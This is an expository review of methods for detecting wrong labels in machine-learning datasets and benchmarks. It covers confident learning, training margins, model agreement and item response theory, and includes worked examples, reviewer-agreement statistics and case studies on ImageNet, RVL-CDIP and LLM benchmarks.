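Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) apply confident learning to multi-label data in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*. They treat each category as a yes-or-no question about whether the label applies, run confident learning on each question separately, and flag an example if any of its answers looks wrong.

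To rank the examples, the algorithms first score whether each label is correctly present or absent. The score is the classifier's probability for the label if it is present, and one minus that probability if it is absent. Suppose a recording is labelled "child" and "female" but not "male", and the classifier gives these categories probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so "female" looks wrong and "male" may be missing.

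They then combine the scores into one, starting with the highest and giving each new score a weight of 0.8:

- Start with 0.9.
- Add the next score: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.
- Add the lowest score: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.244.

If the score for "male" had been 0.9 instead of 0.3, the result would have been 0.34. The lowest score is 0.2 in both cases, but the recording with two doubtful answers comes earlier in the queue.

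Using this method, Thyagarajan and colleagues estimated that more than 30,000 pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have wrong or missing tags. So many of the 50 most suspect pictures had a wrong "no beard" tag that they left most of these out of their illustration to show a wider variety of errors. The repeated errors may mean that annotators misunderstood the tag, which records an absence.

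The multi-label version suits some overlaps better than the original. If a woollen cardigan is labelled only "cardigan", the method can correctly flag "wool" as missing. But because it treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, it doesn't show which category replaced which, so it can't produce a table of category pairs to merge.

*Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) extends this version to pictures in which annotators have drawn a box around each object. The method groups the annotators' boxes with the boxes that a model predicts in nearly the same place, and scores each group as a multi-label example. A group with only predicted boxes suggests that an annotator missed an object, a group with only annotators' boxes suggests that no object is there, and different labels within a group suggest that a label is wrong. In tests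 with deliberately altered boxes, the method found nearly 80% of the altered boxes and flagged fewer than 10% of the others.

### What reviewers made of the flags in 2021

The first large check of confident learning on real benchmarks covered ten test sets of images, text and audio. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers review every flagged label in eight of the test sets and a random sample of the flagged labels in the two largest.

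Five workers saw each example, along with typical examples of its original category and of the category that confident learning suggested. They said whether the example belonged to the first category, the second, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the original label, that label counted as an error.

On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The share ranged from 15% for MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. Four of the datasets show how varied the results were:

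| Dataset | Flags reviewed | Original label upheld | Suggested label correct | Both fit | Neither fits | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 85 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 43 |

Most flags in MNIST were mistakes by the classifier, such as on badly drawn digits, as expected in a dataset with few wrong labels. In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, but the suggested label was correct for only 49% of these. Both labels fitted another 20%, which suggests that the categories overlap or that the pictures show several things.

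For 20 Newsgroups, the workers reached no majority on more than half of the confirmed errors. That fits a dataset whose labels record where someone posted a message rather than what it is about.

The workers compared only two categories, so "neither" could mean that a third category was right or that ImageNet had no suitable category. They were not experts, and probably could not tell a polecat from a domestic ferret. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found a few cases where all five workers agreed on a wrong correction. Other labels were right but looked wrong because the picture was unusual, such as a view from a cockpit labelled as an aeroplane.

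Nobody reviewed the labels the method had not flagged, so the average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum. For ImageNet the minimum was 5.8%, about half the share of wrong labels that Volkov and colleagues found by checking every picture. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models in the 2021 study, but it showed that the ranking could be fragile.

### Training loss and margins

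Cross-validation requires several extra rounds of training, but other methods use the output of a single classifier while it trains. The simplest measure is the loss, a penalty that is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the example's label. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. In a single-label dataset, sorting from highest to lowest by this loss gives the same order as sorting from lowest to highest by self-confidence, if both use the same probabilities.

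The time of measurement matters, because a network first learns patterns that many examples share and only later fits the exceptions. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) therefore averages the margin over all epochs, or passes through the training data:

average margin = (1/T) × sum over T epochs of (score for the label − highest score for another category)

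Suppose a dog labelled "bird" has margins of −4, −2 and 1 in three epochs. The classifier predicts "bird" by the third epoch, but the average margin of −1.67 still makes the label suspect. The method sets the cutoff by adding fake examples that behave like mislabelled ones during training. Real examples with similar or lower averages count as suspect.

A related method, dataset cartography, instead averages the probability the model assigns to the label and sorts examples into easy, hard and ambiguous ones. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) uses both measures with classifiers made of many decision trees, treating each tree as an epoch.

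These methods need records from the training run, but often only the finished model is available. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how much information the finished model's predictions lose. They trained image classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 with many human labelling errors and estimated the share of wrong labels in several ways.

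| Estimate | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| True share of wrong labels | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Prediction differs from label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Internal features closer to another category | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 38.8% | 28.9% |

After 40 epochs, the classifier had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, so it agreed with them. Li and colleagues' own method uses gradients, which record how training would adjust the network's weights to fit an example better. A memorised label has a very small gradient, but the pattern of adjustments still resembles that of the example's true category. The method gives each example the label of the closest other category and flags the example if its pattern then fits better.

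Across 11 sets of noisy labels, this method had a precision of 94%, compared with 85% for confident learning. Because it needed no further training, it took 14 seconds rather than 23 minutes. But the number of labels that confident learning flagged was closer to the number that were wrong (93% of it, compared with 74% for this method).

A good estimate of the number does not mean that the flags are good, as an equation in the paper makes clear:

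share flagged = true share of wrong labels × recall / precision

If 10% of labels are wrong and both precision and recall are 50%, the method flags 10% of the labels. Its estimate of the error rate is correct, even though half of the labels it flags are correct and it misses half of the wrong ones.

The gradient method is also weakest where categories are similar. In CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the wrong labels from a different broad group than the true category, but only 28% of those from the same group, which are the most important errors to find when looking for overlapping categories.

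### Agreement among several models

Another approach is to flag an example when several classifiers predict a different label from the one it was given. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) compares two rules. A majority filter flags an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a consensus filter flags it only if all of them do. The consensus filter discards fewer correctly labelled examples but keeps more mislabelled ones.

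If three classifiers each make independent mistakes on 10% of correctly labelled examples, a majority will be wrong on 2.8% of them and all three on only 0.1%. Real classifiers' mistakes are less independent. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their answers had been unrelated.

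In 134 of the questions, all the models with a readable answer agreed on the same option, which differed from the benchmark's. The paper puts these questions first for human review, which is sensible because the models often share mistakes. In the word-sense study, lexicographers kept 96 of the 363 labels that most of the GPT-5.5 variants had rejected.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic language models, takes every benchmark question that at least one strong model got wrong and has three models from different companies review each one independently. This selection rule catches more candidates than a consensus filter would, but it still misses any bad question that all the strong models answered as the benchmark expected. Besides wrong answer keys, the problems included questions with several correct options (12%), no correct option (9%) or missing context (7%).

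Some test sets are built by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. This is almost the same rule that algorithms use to find suspect labels, though it is applied by accident, which is why *Hard or Mislabeled?* found so many wrong labels in these test sets.

### Auditing benchmarks with item response theory

Counting votes gives weak and strong models equal weight. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the difference between them as evidence. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the test takers are 114 language models, and each question's label is the answer the benchmark marks as correct.

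The probability that a model matches this answer is:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.
- c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer, for example by guessing.
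- d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it.

For a sound question with four options, c might be 0.25 and d might be 1. If a is 2 and b is 0, a weak model with an ability of −1 has a 34% chance of answering correctly, and a strong one with an ability of 1 has a 91% chance. A harder question lowers both chances, but the strong model still does better.

Now suppose that c is 0.7 and d is 0. The weak model matches the benchmark's answer 62% of the time and the strong one only 8%. The benchmark's answer is probably wrong, and the weak models have made the same mistake. Difficulty cannot explain the gap, because a hard question should be harder for the weak model too.

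Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from questions on which the generally stronger models tend to do better. They then hold those abilities fixed and fit two curves to each question, one with d set to 1 and one with d set to 0. They flag the question if the curve with d set to 0 fits the models' answers better. Estimating d directly worked less well, partly because most of the estimates were almost exactly 1, which made the questions hard to rank.

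They applied this to seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions. Three have factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, a model is given several responses to a request and has to choose the one labelled as best.

The method flagged 874 questions. For 81% of these, the marked answer was wrong or no single answer was best, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspect questions, excluding subjective ones, the marked answer was wrong in 95%. A much simpler rule, counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the marked answer, reached 91.5%.

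GPT-5.4 made the judgements behind these percentages after it was given other models' arguments for each side. It was also one of the 114 models tested. Removing it from the test hardly changed the ranking, but strong models may make the same errors. Land and Bikel checked the most suspect questions by hand, except those in the expert-written GPQA Diamond. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended an answer when the question was a matter of taste.

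The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the 100 most suspect questions had wrong labels, but with only seven models this fell to 71%. The method cannot assess a question that every model gets wrong, because strong and weak models do equally badly on it. Land and Bikel set aside 27 such questions and read them separately. They judged 22 mislabelled and the other five subjective, so failure by every model was a strong sign of a faulty question here.

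### Answers that are right only by construction

The most common source of error was a rule that the benchmark's makers used to create the labels. RM-Bench, for instance, starts with a good response and a copy containing deliberate mistakes, then produces short and long versions of both. Its hard questions pair the short version of the good response with a long, neatly formatted version of the flawed one. These pairs are meant to test whether models prefer style to accuracy, but shortening the good response sometimes removes everything useful.

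Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the questions they tested in RM-Bench's hard chat section. One request asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response marked as better only restates the task in one sentence, while the one marked as worse is a working program. In these cases, "better response" is an artefactual category, because it records which text the benchmark's makers started from.

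Automatic checks can create the same problem. One version of a JavaScript program returned only the second of the two numbers it had to return. The benchmark marked it as correct because the tests did not cover that error.

Other errors came from older datasets. One question is how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The original answer was 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options that a later team added. A calculus problem originally had the right answer, but the key changed to a wrong number when someone converted the problem to multiple choice, and the mistake carried over into a third benchmark.

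A smaller group of questions had no single best answer. In one, two options gave the same coordinates and differed only by a space. In another, a carriage cost $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost", which could mean $30 for every later hour or a price that doubles every hour.

Wrong answers in a benchmark can also be evidence of what a model was trained on. One reward model, a type of model trained to score responses, matched 78% of the flagged answers on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmarks' questions or data made by the same rules. Land and Bikel had no access to that training data and could not tell which.

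Land and Bikel also describe a case in which the method flags a correct answer. They treated all the answers in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, as correct because they could not check them reliably. The method flagged six of the 165. On such questions, weak models guess and are sometimes right by luck, while stronger models have learned enough to choose the same plausible wrong answer. The chance that a model's answer matches the label then falls as ability rises, just as it does when the label is wrong, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which is the case.

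## Is the classifier wrong, the label wrong, or the category unclear?

Every method of finding suspect labels produces a list of examples for someone to check. If a page is labelled "memo" and a classifier predicts "report", it is better for the reviewer to decide which categories fit the page before looking at the two answers. Asking which answer is right assumes that exactly one of them is, when both or neither may fit.

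### Judging a disputed case

The reviewer needs written criteria for each category before starting. Without them, it is easy to stretch a category to suit whichever answer looks better for the page at hand. The reviewer then lists every category that fits, without knowing which answer came from the dataset and which from the classifier. Comparing the list with the two answers gives one of four results:

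| | Prediction fits | Prediction does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | several categories fit | the classifier is wrong |
| Label does not fit | the label is wrong | both are wrong |

If both are wrong, the reviewer should also record whether another category fits or none does.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they are unsure. The expert who relabelled ImageNet's weasel and mink images for Kisel and colleagues could mark an image "ambiguous" if it was blurred, showed the animal from too far away or hid its distinguishing features. Without that option, the expert would have had to guess, and nobody could later have separated the guesses from the confident answers.

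Criteria usually change once reviewers start using them. Larson and Leach drafted their criteria for RVL-CDIP using 16,000 pages and revised them while reviewing all 400,000. After each change, someone has to recheck the pages judged under the old wording.

### Memos that are also reports

Lim and colleagues wrote criteria for Tobacco3482's categories before reviewing its pages. For example, a letter has physical addresses and usually a greeting and sign-off. A memo is addressed to a person or organisation, often with "To" and "From" lines, so a "file note" addressed to nobody is not a memo.

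The error rates given earlier for this dataset come from 258 pages that belonged in a different category, 151 that fitted none of the ten and 583 that fitted several. About 24% of the "letter" labels were wrong, and most of the mislabelled pages were memos. "Scientific" had almost as many wrong labels, and another 14.6% of its pages fitted no category.

"Memo" was the category that overlapped most with others, mainly with "report". More than half of the 583 pages with several valid labels were both memos and reports. The criteria define a memo mostly by how it is addressed and a report mostly by what it contains, so a page can be both. A reviewer who recorded only wrong labels would have missed this overlap, and "memo" would have looked like one of the soundest categories, because only 0.5% of its labels were wrong.

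The archive's own records also show some overlap. Lim and colleagues found entries for 1,707 of the pages, and 134 of these had more than one of the ten categories.

The review had no code for "unsure", and Lim and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers agreed, so it is hard to know how many of the 583 cases were borderline.

### Reviews that every classifier missed

In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (2024), de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues asked people to explain why reviews had been misclassified by all of their classifiers. The reviews were labelled positive or negative and came from one set of Amazon product reviews and two sets of film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie, with 60 drawn from each set.

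Two evaluators from computer science and two from linguistics judged each review. They first said who had misclassified it ("model", "human" or "I don't know"), then chose one of six reasons.

| Reviews | Model wrong | Dataset's label wrong | Don't know, or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| PangMovie | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| VaderMovie | almost 80% | 7% | 15% |

The evaluators blamed a "human" for a third of the Amazon errors, but the labels came from customers' star ratings, not from annotators. Four or five stars meant positive, and one or two meant negative. One "positive" review complains that a rope broke off after a couple of months. The customer must have given it at least four stars, perhaps by mistake or because the rope was otherwise good. The label matches the rating but misdescribes the text.

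The most common reason for the Amazon errors, at 30%, was ambivalence. An ambivalent review contains both praise and criticism, and neither predominates. One customer, for example, found a product expensive but possibly better than soap. Neither "positive" nor "negative" suits such a review, but evaluators couldn't say so when answering the first question. They could only blame the model, blame the dataset or say that they didn't know.

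This probably inflates the number of errors attributed to the models. The evaluators thought the text contained clear enough cues for the right answer in only about half of those cases. They also knew which label came from the model, which may have influenced which label they judged to be wrong.

De Andrade and colleagues describe the agreement between evaluators as high because a majority gave the same answer to the first question for 86.7% of the reviews. But they counted two votes out of four as a majority if the other two votes differed from each other. By this rule, four people choosing at random among three answers would produce a majority 78% of the time.

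### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem when two people have labelled the same examples:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept using the categories at the same rates but assigned them at random. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 pages:

| | Second reviewer: letter | Second reviewer: memo |
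|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: letter | 65 | 5 |
| First reviewer: memo | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 85 pages, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first reviewer called 70% of the pages letters and the second called 75% letters. By chance, both would say "letter" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the pages and "memo" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, so expected agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means the reviewers achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance.

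Applying the same correction to the majorities in the sentiment study gives (0.867 − 0.778) / (1 − 0.778) = 0.40, which is much less impressive than 86.7%. The comparison is only rough, because kappa normally measures agreement between individuals.

### Sorting ImageNet errors automatically

Reviewing every error by hand is impossible when there are hundreds of classifiers. Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to sort the errors of 962 ImageNet classifiers. It tries six explanations in order, starting with the one least damaging to the classifier, and stops at the first that applies:

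1. The predicted category means the same as the labelled one or contains it, as "tusker" contains "African elephant".
2. The prediction names something else in the picture, such as the barn behind an ox.
3. The prediction is easily confused with a correct label, such as "cornet" for a French horn.
4. The picture shows something that has no ImageNet category, and the prediction is the nearest thing. One classifier called a butterflyfish a "rock beauty", which is another fish.
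5. The example is untypical, such as a whistle that a classifier took for perfume.
6. The prediction often appears alongside a correct label, such as "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains but no skis.

Any error left over counts as an unexplained failure of the classifier.

The program treats predictions caught by the first two steps as correct. The second step alone accounted for up to 60% of a classifier's apparent errors. The fourth step, which looks for objects that have no ImageNet category, is the hardest to automate because no list of ImageNet labels can include them. In this step, the program first checks whether any of the ten most similar training pictures belongs to the same group of categories as the prediction. It then has CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, choose among related names from inside and outside ImageNet. If CLIP chooses a name from outside, the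 program concludes that the object has no ImageNet category.

Peychev and colleagues compared the program with a panel of experts who had explained 378 errors by one classifier. The program left 62 unexplained. For the other 316, it chose the same explanation as the panel 73.1% of the time. However, both attributed most errors to confusion between similar categories, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published counts give an expected chance agreement of 52% and a kappa of 0.44.

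Some of the disagreement arises because the program follows its steps in a fixed order. When two explanations apply, it always assigns the milder one, while the experts could choose either. Peychev and colleagues re-examined the 85 errors that the program and the panel had explained differently, and considered the panel's explanation clearly better for only 32.

The fixed order allows consistent comparisons between classifiers, although it also favours them. The program still depends on human judgement, since people supplied the additional labels, the groups of similar categories and the list of untypical pictures. Using it on a new dataset would mean repeating much of that work.

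### What agreement reveals about a category

A careless reviewer tends to lower agreement in every category, so if two reviewers agree well on most categories but poorly on one, a vague definition is a more likely cause than carelessness. The examples in that category may also just be harder to judge, so some of the disputed ones are worth reading.

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, found a gap in their own instructions by checking how well they agreed. They had sorted datasets by which aspects of a good argument each one measured, and two more team members then classified ten of the papers again. Kappa was between 0.70 and 1.0 for the four main aspects but averaged 0.52 across all 23 categories. Fallacies were one clear source of disagreement, because a mistake in reasoning can affect any aspect of an argument, so the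 team revised the guidelines to cover fallacies.

Disagreement was also concentrated in a few categories in *FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026), a dataset of 87,637 French news articles sorted into seven newspaper desks. For 72% of the articles, the label comes from the web address, which names the section where the outlet published the article. A language model labelled the rest, whose addresses were missing or unclear.

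Sobhy checked 300 of the model's labels against those of a second model and two people. One person settled the cases where the two models differed, and the other saw only the headline and text. The two people agreed on 84.0% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.806. The raw agreement is almost the same as in the example of letters and memos, but kappa is much higher because people choosing among seven categories seldom agree by chance.

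The disagreements were concentrated in "society", "culture and leisure" and "economy". The first two are broad by design. Sobhy had put health and much of the environmental news under "society", and news about the media under "culture and leisure", because those sections were too small to be categories of their own.

"Economy" was the least clear category in a second test, on articles from four outlets that were not in the dataset. A person who could not see the outlet or the address chose the same desk as the outlet for 82.6% of 270 articles, but for only 22 of the 40 economy articles (55%). The best classifier identified 51.7% of the economy articles in a larger sample, and put most of the others under "society" or "politics". As Sobhy notes, 40 articles are too few to show that the classifier has reached a human limit. Still, a category's boundary is more likely to be unclear when a person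 and a classifier both have trouble with it than when only the classifier does.

High agreement, by contrast, does not prove that a category is valid. Sobhy used 74 fixed rules to turn web addresses into desks. Two people applying those rules would always agree, giving a kappa of 1. The labels would reliably record where outlets publish their articles, but would be a poor guide to which articles readers consider economic news.

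People can also agree on a wrong label because they all lack the same knowledge. The Mechanical Turk workers, for example, sometimes unanimously chose a wrong correction. Kisel and colleagues point out that majority voting cannot detect such shared mistakes.

### Disagreements worth keeping

The procedure so far treats disagreement as a fault to repair. Many researchers who work on language object to this, because people can have good reasons for giving the same example different labels. They call these differences human label variation and argue that datasets should preserve them.

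The argument is strongest for questions about preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) discusses two datasets in which people compared responses from AI models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, but earlier research attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements purely to annotation errors. Replacing the votes with a single winner hides that some people preferred the other response.

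Differences between annotators are often impossible to recover later. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments and found that only 24 included each annotator's individual answers. In three datasets, the creators had excluded annotators who disagreed with the others, which raises agreement without making the categories clearer.

Some disagreements are errors, so researchers need a way to separate them from legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give reasons for their labels. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

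Suppose the first sentence is "A man is carrying a guitar case" and the second is "The man is a musician". One annotator might answer "neutral" because the man could be carrying it for a friend. Another might say that the second sentence follows, because people with guitar cases usually play the guitar. Both answers are understandable. But an annotator who answers "contradiction" after misreading "musician" as "magician" has made an error.

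Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label, without knowing who had written it, making 7,732 judgements in all. A label counts as variation if the reasons for it are valid and as an error if they are not. The researchers also tested whether automatic methods could distinguish errors from variation. GPT-4 did best of these methods, but not as well as people.

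The two-month gap is useful because annotators can reject their own earlier reasoning. If they do, the original label was probably a slip. If they stand by it while others reject it, the disagreement more likely reflects a lasting difference in how people understand the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the repeated judgements to estimate separately each item's difficulty and how consistently annotators differ.

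Collecting and judging explanations takes far more work than collecting labels, so *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can write and check the explanations instead. This would save work, but a model would then determine which reasons count as valid, which is the point in dispute.

For labels on a scale, the size of a disagreement is also a clue to its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes adjacent errors, such as choosing "slightly toxic" instead of "moderately toxic", from distant ones. Adjacent errors typically reflect an unclear boundary between two levels. Categories without an order, such as "letter" and "invoice", don't provide this clue.

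Annotators sometimes still disagree when all their reasons are valid, and researchers differ over what to do about it. Harvey and colleagues list subjectivity as a separate source of annotation problems, for labels that depend on an annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions. They recommend clearer instructions or better categories, as they do for ambiguity. This would work for the guitar case, since a rule could define "follows" as either "certainly follows" or "probably follows", but it would work less well for judging which response is better, because a detailed rule would replace the annotators' preferences with those of its author.

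Preserving variation in the labels also makes little sense when the question has a factual answer. If three people call an animal a polecat and two call it a ferret, the split reflects differences between the people and does not mean that the animal is 60% polecat.

Some pages fit two categories, such as a page that is both a memo and a report. If ten annotators had to choose one label for it, they might split evenly even though all ten would have accepted both. Publishing their individual votes would make this look like a difference of opinion. Letting each annotator choose several labels would show whether they disagree.

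### How reliable are the reviewers?

Several teams have relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures, and their results often differ. Kisel and colleagues compared the results in 2024 and found that about 57% of the pictures had been reviewed more than once. Every study that reviewed them gave the same labels for about 58% of those pictures, or 33% of the whole set.

This comparison is strict because Kisel and colleagues counted one study's result only if all five workers per picture agreed, although the study itself had required three. The teams' estimates of how many pictures need several labels range from 11.0% to the 33.3% that Volkov and colleagues found in 2026, partly because some teams' rules led them to list more of the objects in a picture. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every object, but changed this rule because the results depended on how hard each person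 looked.

The studies agreed mostly on easy pictures. The original label was correct for nearly 94% of the pictures they agreed on. They agreed much less often on pictures whose labels needed correcting.

Even trained annotators make many mistakes on such pictures. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had a team relabel the pictures in 625 ImageNet categories. They then returned to the 2,972 pictures for which the team had rejected the original label and chosen one or more others. For each picture, annotators saw four answers in random order, with the sources hidden: the original label, the team's correction, and predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

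GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the team's correction for about half of these pictures. The annotators' decisions in those disputed cases were as follows:

| Decision | Team had chosen one label | Team had chosen several |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with the team's | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Kept at least some of the team's labels and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
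| Made another change | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Among the disputed pictures to which the team had given a single label, the second review found that label completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. This rate can't be applied to all the corrections, because these pictures were difficult and GPT-4o had also disagreed with the team about them. But the second review was clearly worthwhile, and GPT-4o's disagreements were a good way to choose which pictures needed it.

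Some of the changes may be due to anchoring, the tendency to move towards an answer one has already seen. Hiding the source of a suggestion stops annotators from trusting or distrusting it because it came from a model, but they still see it. Volkov and colleagues, who used a similar method for the whole validation set, acknowledge that anonymous predictions may still influence annotators, but do not estimate by how much.

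The annotators rejected GPT-4o's answer in nearly half of the disputed cases, so they did not simply follow it. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the accepted answers they would have reached unaided. Researchers could test this by hiding the suggestions for a random half of the pictures and comparing how often annotators choose the model's answer in each half.

Suggestions are still useful, because nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind. In the first round of relabeling, annotators saw a model's 20 most likely categories for each picture, which kept them from overlooking many objects. A reasonable compromise is to have annotators record their own answer first, then show them the suggestions and let them revise it. If the dataset keeps both answers, its users can see how often the suggestions changed an answer.

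## Which label problems do classifier errors fail to reveal?

A reviewer who checks only the labels that differ from a classifier's predictions will miss the wrong labels that match them. There can be many of these, because a classifier learns the consistent mistakes in its training labels.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 fax cover sheets. Annotators should have labelled them all "form" but labelled 90 of them "letter". A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict "letter" for all 100. Its predictions match the 90 wrong labels and differ from the 10 right ones. A reviewer who checks only the mismatches will see 10 correct labels and conclude that the classifier was wrong.

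Cross-validation does not reveal these wrong labels, because most of the other cover sheets have the same wrong label and the classifier learns the mistake from them. If only 10 of the 100 labels had been wrong, the classifier would have learned to label cover sheets "form", and its predictions would have disagreed with those 10 labels.

Northcutt and colleagues' proof that confident learning can find every wrong label does not cover cases like this. It assumes that all forms are equally likely to be mislabelled, but the cover sheets are much more likely to be mislabelled than the other forms.

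Label errors that always go the same way can be hard to detect even when most labels are right. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain categories of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to one fixed, similar category. They measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confident learning scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100, compared with an average of 0.97 on 11 sets of labels with other kinds of error. Li and colleagues' own gradient method scored 0.99 and 0.94, but the correct label was still the most common one in every category.

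### A review of 400,000 labels

Many wrong labels can stay hidden in a real benchmark, as they did in RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach drafted the criteria that its creators never published, then organised a review of every label.

Seven undergraduate volunteers did most of the reviewing over about two years. They received pages in batches of 1,000 that shared a label, along with the criteria for that category, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the review is more likely to have missed wrong labels than to have flagged correct ones. The volunteers also knew which label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Their agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories was 0.74, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

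About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, counting pages that fit several categories or none. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for "resume" to 31.3% for "letter", and the second-highest rate was 17.4%, for "budget". The correct labels for another 1.0% of pages remained uncertain.

The reviewers found a better category for 15,366 pages. Many of these corrections followed a few patterns:

| Original label | Pages relabelled | Most common new label |
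|---|---|---|
| letter | 3,878 | memo (83.9%) |
| invoice | 2,129 | budget (86.7%) |
| budget | 2,120 | invoice (70.7%) |
| questionnaire | 1,494 | letter (65.1%) |
| scientific publication | 597 | news article (91.8%) |

Similar numbers of pages were relabelled from budget to invoice and from invoice to budget, as one would expect where nobody had defined the boundary. Between letters and memos, the errors went almost entirely one way, with 3,253 pages relabelled from letter to memo and only 92 from memo to letter. The same patterns of error occur in the training, validation and test pages, so a classifier that learns them in training can repeat them on the test.

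Some classifiers must have reproduced labels that do not fit the page. The highest published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, so the model's predictions differed from only 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The review found 3,677 test pages whose label did not fit, either because another category was right or because none was. Even if all 480 differences fell on those pages, the model would have reproduced 3,197 of the 3,677 labels that did not fit, or 87%.

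### Clues that help a classifier repeat a mistake

The simplest case is the placeholder page reading "image not available", which appears 54 times in the test set. Of these pages, 43 are labelled "advertisement" and 11 are labelled something else. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them predict "advertisement" for all 54 pages.

Any method that looks for disagreement would find nothing wrong with the 43 pages and would suggest relabelling the other 11 as "advertisement", which is no better. A consensus of 45 classifiers is very weak evidence here because they all learned from the same labels.

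A classifier's agreement with the label is harder to explain for memos labelled "letter". Most memos in the dataset are labelled "memo", so a classifier that relied on their content should predict "memo" for the mislabelled ones too, and expose the error. To predict "letter", it must use some other clue.

Classifier errors may fail to reveal a wrong label when the training set contains a near-copy of the test page. The copy probably has the same wrong label, which the classifier can then repeat. About 35.2% of all test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, such as a second scan of the same page or the same form with different details. Among the test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, 48.4% do.

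The parties to the tobacco litigation also stamped identification codes on the pages to keep track of them. In a sample of 11,200 pages, 92% had at least one code. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because similar documents came from the same files.

Larson and Leach trained a classifier using only information about the codes, such as their position, size and digits. It predicted the correct label for 69.2% of the test pages, whereas random guessing would get about 6%. CLIP, which was given the whole page but had not been trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 43.7%. The code-based classifier identified 94% of the "handwritten" pages but only 36% of the letters. It did well on the "handwritten" pages because 99.9% of the codes in that category begin with a 5.

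Ordinary classifiers use the codes too. When Larson and Leach erased them from the test pages, the accuracy of seven image classifiers fell by 3.1 to 4.8 percentage points. It fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 pages that fitted no category, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure, and by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

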